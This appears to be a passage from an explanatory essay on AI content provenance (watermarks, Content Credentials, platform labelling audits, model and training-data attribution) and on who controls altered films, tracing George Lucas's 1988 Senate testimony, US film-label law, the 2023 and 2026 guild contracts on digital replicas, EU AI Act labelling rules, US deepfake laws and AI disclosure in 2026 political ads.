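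OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company began using SynthID on images in May 2026, when it already used Content Credentials. Content Credentials hold more information than a SynthID watermark, but uploading a file or taking a screenshot can remove them. The watermark is more likely to survive. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July.

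| | SynthID | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds | A faint signal in the picture or sound | A signed record attached to the file |
| Who can read it | People with access to a participating company's checking tool | Anyone with software that supports the standard |
| What finding it shows | A participating company's AI tool produced the file | Who signed the record, and what they said about how the file was made |
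| What its absence shows | Very little | Very little |

A missing mark proves little, because the clip's generator may not add marks or the mark may have been lost later. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no definite answer when it finds no mark. At launch, the tool also covered only OpenAI's own output, so it could fail to flag a picture from another company's model.

A mark can also fail to show what AI did. If someone uses an AI tool to retouch a real photograph, the result may carry the same watermark as a picture the tool generated from scratch. In a film, a mark on a finished shot would not show whether AI had generated the actor or removed a cable behind them.

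Still, software detects a known mark far more reliably than it identifies fakes by their appearance. NewsGuard found that Gemini did poorly on Sora's videos but recognised all five test images from Google's own image generator, even without their visible watermarks. This partly supports Lucas, though Gemini presumably succeeded because Google had embedded its invisible SynthID watermark in the images when it generated them.

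### How often platforms show the marks

Most people will never run a checking tool, so they depend on social media platforms to read marks and display a label. In a Washington Post test stored in the AI Incident Database, reporters uploaded an AI video to eight platforms. All eight removed the provenance record, and only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own AI tools.

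A second audit, with more than 200 images and videos, found some improvement. Indicator reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Part of the problem arose before upload, because Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai website, even though it helps run the group behind the standard.

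Since August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required many AI companies to offer the public a way to check whether content came from their systems. That month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies. The researchers could find no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator.

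These tests were easy because the researchers used well-known tools and did not try to deceive anyone. The poor results had more to do with how companies used the technology than with what it could do. Lucas says "AI can do that", but he does not address whether companies will use it that way.

### Which model made a clip

"Where it came from" could mean which AI model made a clip. If the clip has no mark, software has to look for traces typical of one model.

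In *SAGA*, Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) at YouTube, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Riverside first trained a network to separate real from generated video, then used a small number of labelled examples to train it to identify the generator. The network identified the source correctly about 95% of the time on a set of videos that included real footage and the output of 19 generators.

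Most of those generators are now old, and the network was weaker on the best-known one, Sora, identifying 73% of its clips. That figure is uncertain, because all the reported accuracies for Sora are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that the test may have included only 15 Sora clips. The network also chooses from a fixed list of generators, so it can't identify a new one.

*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) looks for the clip whose traces most closely match those of the clip in question, which avoids training a network for each set of generators. Its first match came from the right generator only 20.5% of the time, which beat earlier methods on the same benchmark but is too unreliable to support an accusation. This result and the one for the trained method come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much the extra training helps.

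Identifying the model also wouldn't identify the person who used it, whom Lucas wants held responsible. To find out who generated a particular clip with Kling, an investigator would probably need the company's account records. An open model running on someone's own computer may leave no such records.

### Which works shaped a clip

Artists and studios may care more about which films a model was trained on. Neither SynthID nor Content Credentials shows this, since a record that a model made a picture need not describe the model's training data.

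Researchers try to estimate how much each training clip affected a generated clip. They calculate how the model's weights would have to change to make it better at producing the generated clip, then do the same for each training clip. If the two changes point in similar directions, training on that clip probably helped the model produce the generated one.

For example, in a model with only two weights, the change for the generated clip might be (0.6, 0.8), the change for training clip A (0.8, 0.6), and the change for training clip B (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives A a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and B a score of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so clip A is the more likely influence. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to compress these lists of changes before comparing them.

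Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, used this approach to find which clips affected motion in generated video. They gave extra weight to the moving parts of each frame, so that two clips would not match just because they had the same background. They tested the scores by training a model further on only the highest-scoring 10% of 10,000 clips. Viewers preferred its motion to that of a model trained on the full set in 53% of comparisons and preferred the full-set model's motion in 32%, which is evidence that the scores had identified clips that affected motion.

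But those 10,000 clips came from fine-tuning, a late stage of training. The model had already learned from a far larger collection, and Wu and colleagues say such collections are generally inaccessible. Their method can suggest which fine-tuning clips taught a model to make a ball bounce, but it does not trace that ability back to the earlier training data.

The training images that look most like a generated picture are not necessarily the ones that most influenced it. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested methods for tracing a picture to its training images by removing the images each one identified, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it became at producing the picture. Removing images that merely looked similar was not guaranteed to make much difference. A model may have been trained on a thousand pictures of similar deserts, so losing the closest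 match might hardly matter.

This also limits what Disney and the other studios can learn from Midjourney's training data. Their experts can search it for frames from *Star Wars*, which should show whether Midjourney copied them, but not how much a particular frame contributed to a particular picture. A system that paid artists according to their influence would have to work out those contributions for millions of works at once, and existing methods give only rankings and estimates.

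### The hidden mark in cinemas

Digital cinema already has a system that can say where a picture came from, though Lucas did not mention it. It relies on the studios' hidden anti-piracy mark, which goes into both the picture and the sound. CreativePro's *Major Movie Studios Specify Digital Watermarking for Digital Cinema* says that the mark can help identify the cinema, the version of the film, and the date and time. It works roughly like this:

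1. The distributor encrypts the film and sends the cinema a digital key that unlocks it on approved equipment.
2. The cinema's server decrypts the film as it plays and adds a mark that nobody in the audience can see or hear.
3. Someone records the screen with a hidden camera and puts the recording online.
4. An investigator reads the mark and looks up the server and the time of the show.

The mark has to carry at least 35 bits of information. Sixteen bits record the time of year to within 15 minutes, and their 65,536 possible values are enough to cover the 35,040 quarter-hours in a year. The other 19 bits identify the location and allow 524,288 values, almost five times the number of digital screens in the world in 2013.

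This is much easier than spotting AI, because the server only has to record its own location and the time. That record identifies the show the pirate attended, but not the pirate.

The system works only because approved projection equipment adds the mark. The studios could insist on this because they controlled the films. *DRM and movie theaters* (Bechtold, 2005) describes 80 pages of security rules, including lists of trusted devices and a way to revoke a device's approval. A manufacturer that left out the mark would risk making a projector that could not play Hollywood films. The studios can also switch off the mark in the picture or the sound, using settings in ISDCF's *DCNC and Metadata Registry*, an industry reference list.

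AI video has no equivalent of the locked film, since a generated clip plays on any phone without a key. Anyone who wants to avoid a watermark can choose a generator that doesn't add one, so an unmarked clip could still be AI-generated even if every large AI company marked its video.

A film studio can require the effects companies it hires to deliver a provenance record with each shot, and refuse to pay for shots without one. If the companies filled in the records honestly, the studio would know which shots involved AI without having to guess from the pixels, but audiences would know only if the studio told them.

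## Who makes the rules when films can be altered

On 3 March 1988 Lucas asked a US Senate subcommittee to protect films from being altered by their owners. The senators were considering what rights American artists should have if the country joined the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty. Countries in the treaty are supposed to let authors object to changes that would damage their reputation, even after they have sold the work. Lawyers call this a moral right. Film directors had no such right under federal law, so whoever owned a film could alter it.

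Colourisation had brought the subject to Congress. Ted Turner, a broadcaster with a large library of old films, was using computers to colour black-and-white ones and had talked of colouring *Citizen Kane*. Lucas expected worse. In his statement, which appears in Force Material's *George Lucas explains why you shouldn't digitally alter films*, he predicted that technology would replace actors with "fresher faces", alter their dialogue and move their lips to match. He also warned that owners might make a new "original" negative and lose the real one. Software can now do all of this. The lip-matching in David Fincher's *Cliff Booth* is a mild example.

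Lucas accused companies of misleading Congress for their own economic interest when they called existing law sufficient. Defenders of the law could cite a 1976 ruling that the broadcaster ABC had mutilated Monty Python's work by cutting 27% of it. But as McNally explains in *Congressional Limits on Technological Alterations to Film*, the comedians won because they held the copyright, which a director working for a studio usually doesn't have.

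Given this testimony, "AI can self-regulate" is an odd summary of Lucas's views. He may have changed his mind in the 38 years since, but when he spoke at length about who should control altered films, he wanted a law because he did not trust the companies. He told A Rabbit's Foot that people who act illegally should face punishment, which is compatible with wanting a law. In 1988, though, he complained that the acts he objected to were legal.

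### The Special Editions

In 1997 Lucas reissued the three original *Star Wars* films with new scenes, digital creatures and altered effects, and he made further changes for later releases. At the end of *Return of the Jedi*, Sebastian Shaw had appeared as the ghost of Anakin Skywalker, the man Darth Vader used to be. For the 2004 DVD, Lucas replaced him with a "fresher face", Hayden Christensen, the young star of the prequels. Shaw had died almost ten years earlier.

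Lucas had already defended such changes in a 1997 interview with *American Cinematographer*, quoted by Force Material. He called it "the director's prerogative, not the studio's, to go back and reinvent a movie". He said films are never finished, only abandoned, and compared the earlier versions to drafts of a play.

That answers only part of what he had told the Senate. He had argued that artists should control their work, and that films belong to the public's cultural history, which nobody should rewrite. Force Material points out that if the public's interest comes first, it matters little who does the rewriting. Lucas had also told the senators that losing original negatives would be a great loss. But by 1997 he expected the old versions of *Star Wars* to disappear as people's videotapes wore out, and he did not seem troubled by this.

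Steven Spielberg, who was due to testify at the same hearing, avoided this difficulty. According to the Los Angeles Times, he based his prepared statement on the artist's rights alone. The public could accept or reject a film, he wrote, but had no right to take part in making it.

Even the director's prerogative covers only one of the three films. Irvin Kershner directed *The Empire Strikes Back* and Richard Marquand, who died in 1987, directed *Return of the Jedi*. Lucas altered those two as their producer, co-author and owner. He could reasonably claim to be the main creator of the whole series, but a studio can also claim to have created a film, and a law on moral rights needs a way to choose between such claims. McNally writes that European countries have tried to settle them with complicated rules on joint authorship, which some scholars consider unworkable.

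### The label law of 1988

Congress approved joining the Berne Convention in October 1988 without expanding artists' moral rights, but by then directors had won something smaller. Schwartz's *The National Film Preservation Act of 1988* describes how. The Directors Guild expected studios and publishers to defeat any proposal in the committee that handled copyright, so two friendly congressmen, Robert Mrazek and Sidney Yates, attached one to a bill funding parks and forestry. A House committee voted 25 to 20 to keep it, with the actor Jimmy Stewart in the room.

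Mrazek's first draft would have let a film's director or screenwriter block the release of an altered version, and would have made owners give colourised films a new title. After months of lobbying, only a labelling rule remained:

- The Librarian of Congress would choose up to 25 important films a year for a National Film Registry, with advice from a board drawn from 13 organisations. Each film had to be at least ten years old.
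- Owners could still alter these films, but anyone who distributed or showed a "materially altered" version had to label it.
- The Librarian could ask the attorney general to go to court. The usual remedy was to add the missing label, and only a pattern of wilful violations could lead to a fine, of up to $10,000.
- The law would expire after three years, so it could cover no more than 75 films.

The label for a colourised film had to state that someone had altered it "without the participation of the principal director, screenwriter, and the other creators". McNally noticed that the law required this wording even if the director had made the change. The Library chose *Star Wars* for the Registry in 1989, so if the law had still applied in 1997, Lucas might have had to show audiences a notice stating that he had not worked on his own Special Edition. Congress had repealed the law by then,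 though Force Material implies that it was still in force and failed to stop him.

Defining a material alteration was the hardest task. In June 1988 the House passed a version of the bill that gave examples, including "substitution of characters' bodies and faces" and significant changes to the plot. The final act mentioned only colourisation and "other fundamental post-production changes" made for marketing purposes, and it exempted customary ways of preparing a film for distribution or broadcast. Replacing an actor, which Lucas had warned about, might still have counted as a fundamental change, but the act no longer listed it as an example.

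Members of Congress also disagreed about what they had passed. Mrazek and Yates said that speeding up a film to fit a television slot was a material alteration, but Senator Dennis DeConcini said it was not. That left the decision to the Librarian and the board. Under their proposed guidelines, cropping a widescreen film for television would count as a material alteration if the average viewer could clearly perceive the change. A test like that would work badly for AI, because alterations convincing enough to go unnoticed would not count.

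Senator Patrick Leahy had helped negotiate the act, but in 1991 he introduced a bill to continue the Registry without the labels. He gave his reasons in the Congressional Record's *National Film Preservation Act* (1991). Labels raised the question of whether anyone except the copyright owner should have rights in a film, and he thought the judiciary committees should settle that first. He also thought the Librarian was not qualified to rule on material alterations. Finally, he feared that the dispute would endanger film preservation, when more than half of the American features made before 1951 had already been lost.

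The act was due to expire in September 1991, and Congress repealed it, including its labeling requirement, on 26 June 1992, according to the U.S. Code's *Secs. 178 to 178l* (1996). The Registry continued under a new law.

### Labels without a law

Turner's company had fought the act but then agreed to put the official label on all its colourised films, including those outside the Registry, which the law did not cover. This was a small concession, since anyone could see that the company had added colour to *The Maltese Falcon*.

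The studios had also preferred to label films themselves. In June 1988 Jack Valenti, the president of the Motion Picture Association of America, offered to label all films but opposed a government commission. By the mid-1990s the studios were putting a notice on videos saying they had modified the film and formatted it to fit a television. An industry representative told a House subcommittee in 1995 that about 90% of the titles in one check carried the notice.

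Directors were not satisfied with the notices, which did not appear on videos released before 1993 or on films sold to local television stations. The notices were also vague. A notice that a film was edited "for content" suggested cuts to sex or violence, when the distributor might have just wanted a shorter film. Directors wanted viewers to know, for example, that five minutes were missing, and wanted space to record an objection. A bill to require this did not become law.

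The studios were fairly reliable about showing the notice once they could choose its wording. An AI label would have the same weakness if studios put "made with the help of AI" on every film.

### What actors and writers negotiated

Film workers have had more success with contracts. In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days, according to Rutgers, and the actors for almost four months. The writers' contract requires companies to tell writers when they give them material made with AI, and bars companies from forcing writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The actors' contract required consent, notice and pay for digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses of real performers. Neither contract banned AI. The actors approved theirs with 78% of the vote, on a turnout of 38%, according to their union,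 SAG-AFTRA (2023).

Both unions agreed new four-year contracts in 2026. The actors' terms on replicas are the more detailed. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes:

- A replica that a producer builds from ordinary footage gets the same protection as one built from a body scan.
- If an actor supplies a replica that already exists, the producer must pay at least the daily minimum for using it. The actor also receives residuals, the payments for later showings, if a live performance would have earned them.
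- During a strike, producers can't use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do.
- If a producer transfers a replica to another company, the producer stays responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union accepts the new owner.

Producers can still alter a performance without asking the actor again, provided they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract limits "scripted" to a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene, so a producer can no longer rewrite the dialogue later and treat it as scripted. Lucas could probably still join two takes of a conversation, as he did throughout *Attack of the Clones*, but he would need consent to give an actor entirely new lines.

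Dubbing shows how slowly such protection can arrive. In 1988, Lucas warned the Senate that dialogue could be altered and actors' lips changed to match. Under the 2023 contract, a producer could still use a replica to make an actor appear to speak another language without the actor's agreement. Producers starting a new film will need consent from 1 July 2027, 39 years after Lucas's warning.

The unions made less progress on synthetic performers. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", had alarmed many of SAG-AFTRA's members, and the union was expected to ask producers to pay into a fund whenever they used such a character. The studios would not accept this "Tilly Tax", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Instead, they agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor,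 who would have to consent and be paid.

A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain over it. If they can't agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, who may award more than a human actor would have earned. If the award were limited to the actor's normal fee, a producer would lose little by trying.

Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty will deter studios, and expects a dispute to take about a month. He may be right about a small role, where a month's delay could cost more than the actor. But a studio might well accept the risk for a synthetic character who leads a series.

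Neither union won control over AI training. A company that licenses scripts to train a commercial generative system must notify the WGA, the writers' union, in writing. The union can ask to discuss payment but can't veto the licence. The actors have a similar clause, which applies when a studio sells a licence to an outside company for a publicly available system. A studio that trains a private model on its own films doesn't have to notify them under that clause.

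Members approved both contracts easily. The writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favor, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026), and the actors' approval was above 91%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. These votes don't prove that the AI terms were popular, since members were also voting on pay, pensions and health insurance.

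### Labels in the European Union

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. People and companies that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic.

The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave more time to generative systems already on the market by that date. Their providers had until 2 December to start marking output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* points out that this was the amendment's only extension under Article 50, although many people saw the amendment as a general delay to the AI Act. The marking duty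 has therefore covered older generators for only a few days, which is too short to judge whether companies are obeying it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. Nobody has to label material published before the rules applied.

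Film-makers get a lighter version of the disclosure rule. If a work is evidently artistic or fictional, they only have to disclose that it contains deepfakes, in a way that does not spoil the viewing. A line in the credits would presumably be enough, so someone watching a de-aged Harrison Ford would learn that AI had altered something in the film, but perhaps not what.

Providers also don't have to mark the output of AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Automatic rotoscoping looks like standard editing, but replacing an actor's mouth movements is harder to classify, and regulators will have to decide many such cases. Congress had the same difficulty in 1988, when it exempted "customary" changes and then argued about which changes were customary.

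The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies that don't follow the code must still obey the underlying law.

### American law on replicas and deepfakes

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 50. Its main federal law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

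Several states already protect such rights. California won't enforce a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a replica if the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the performer had no lawyer or union negotiating the terms. Another California law covers dead performers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people's voices as well as their faces, and New York makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers.

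| Rule | Who must act | Who enforces it | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors' contract, 2026 | Producers bound by the contract | SAG-AFTRA, through arbitration | Damages |
| Writers' contract, 2026 | Companies bound by the contract | The WGA, through arbitration | Whatever the arbitrator orders |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | Mostly national regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
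| Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | Federal prosecutors for people, the Federal Trade Commission for platforms | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child; civil penalties for platforms |
| California, living performers | Companies that want replica rights | The performer, by disputing the contract | The clause has no effect |
| California, dead performers | Anyone who uses a replica in a film or recording without permission | Heirs or other rights holders | $10,000 or their losses, whichever is higher |
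| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Anyone who uses a voice or likeness without permission | Mainly the person affected | Damages and court orders |
| New York advertising law | Advertisers who use synthetic performers | The state | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |

The right to free speech limits how far American lawmakers can go. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the First Amendment. In 1988 one congressman raised a similar objection to the film labels, writing that parts of the proposal "smack[ed] of censorship".

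Most of these laws protect people from misuse of their faces and voices, but do very little for a director whose film has a new owner. In 1990 Congress gave painters and sculptors a limited moral right, but excluded films. After Lucas sold Lucasfilm, Disney could have made its own Special Edition without his consent, unless he had negotiated a right to stop it. The corporate owners he denounced in 1988 can still legally alter most of the films they control, so punishing illegal acts would not affect them.

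### Disclosure in the 2026 elections

Political advertising is a hard test of whether people will disclose their use of AI when they would rather not. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, by the 11th, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose this.

Some of these videos were more harmful than others. Campaigns often used AI for filler they would once have bought as stock footage, and an unlabelled picture of a factory probably misleads few voters. But one advert showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave. The total counts both kinds together, so it doesn't show how many of the unlabelled videos were deceptive. The researchers could also count only the videos they recognised as AI, so if campaigns hid others successfully, the true rate of disclosure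 was even lower.

Some states require disclosure in political adverts, and Google and Meta have their own disclosure rules for political advertisers who use realistic AI images. Those rules rely heavily on advertisers to declare that use themselves. A campaign gains nothing by admitting that a damaging clip is fake, and the election may be over before anyone penalises it. If disclosure works this badly when rivals and reporters are watching, it is unlikely to work better for an obscure clip on social media.

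### When industry rules work

The film industry has made some rules for itself that worked. Its standard for digital projection succeeded because a cinema that ignored it could not show Hollywood films. The contracts on replicas have force because actors and writers can strike, and because an arbitrator, not the studio, decides disputes. Turner's labels had no similar enforcement, but viewers could easily see when a colourised film lacked one. Political advertisers faced neither pressure, since most viewers could not check the video and nobody could withhold anything the campaign needed.

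A rule can also work well for companies and badly for everyone else. Lucasfilm and Pixar apparently kept their agreement not to recruit each other's animators without much trouble, until the Justice Department stopped them. The people affected by a rule therefore need some say in it. Actors had a say in 2023 and 2026, but effects artists, whose work AI may change more, had no part in either union's negotiations.

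AI companies could also make useful rules, such as a shared watermark. But a company that adds one may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A law that applies to all providers reduces that problem, much as federal standards did when they required every carmaker to fit seat belts. The EU's marking rule works this way. It also takes effect before a fake spreads, while the punishment Lucas proposes requires someone to find the offender afterward. Some people will still avoid the marks, so prosecution will still be needed.

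Contracts have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the union's bargaining power. Studios agreed to the rules on replicas because they could not make films without actors. If synthetic performers become good enough to play leading roles, and audiences accept them, a strike will be less of a threat. The actors' contract expires on 30 June 2030, and the union may find the next one harder to win.
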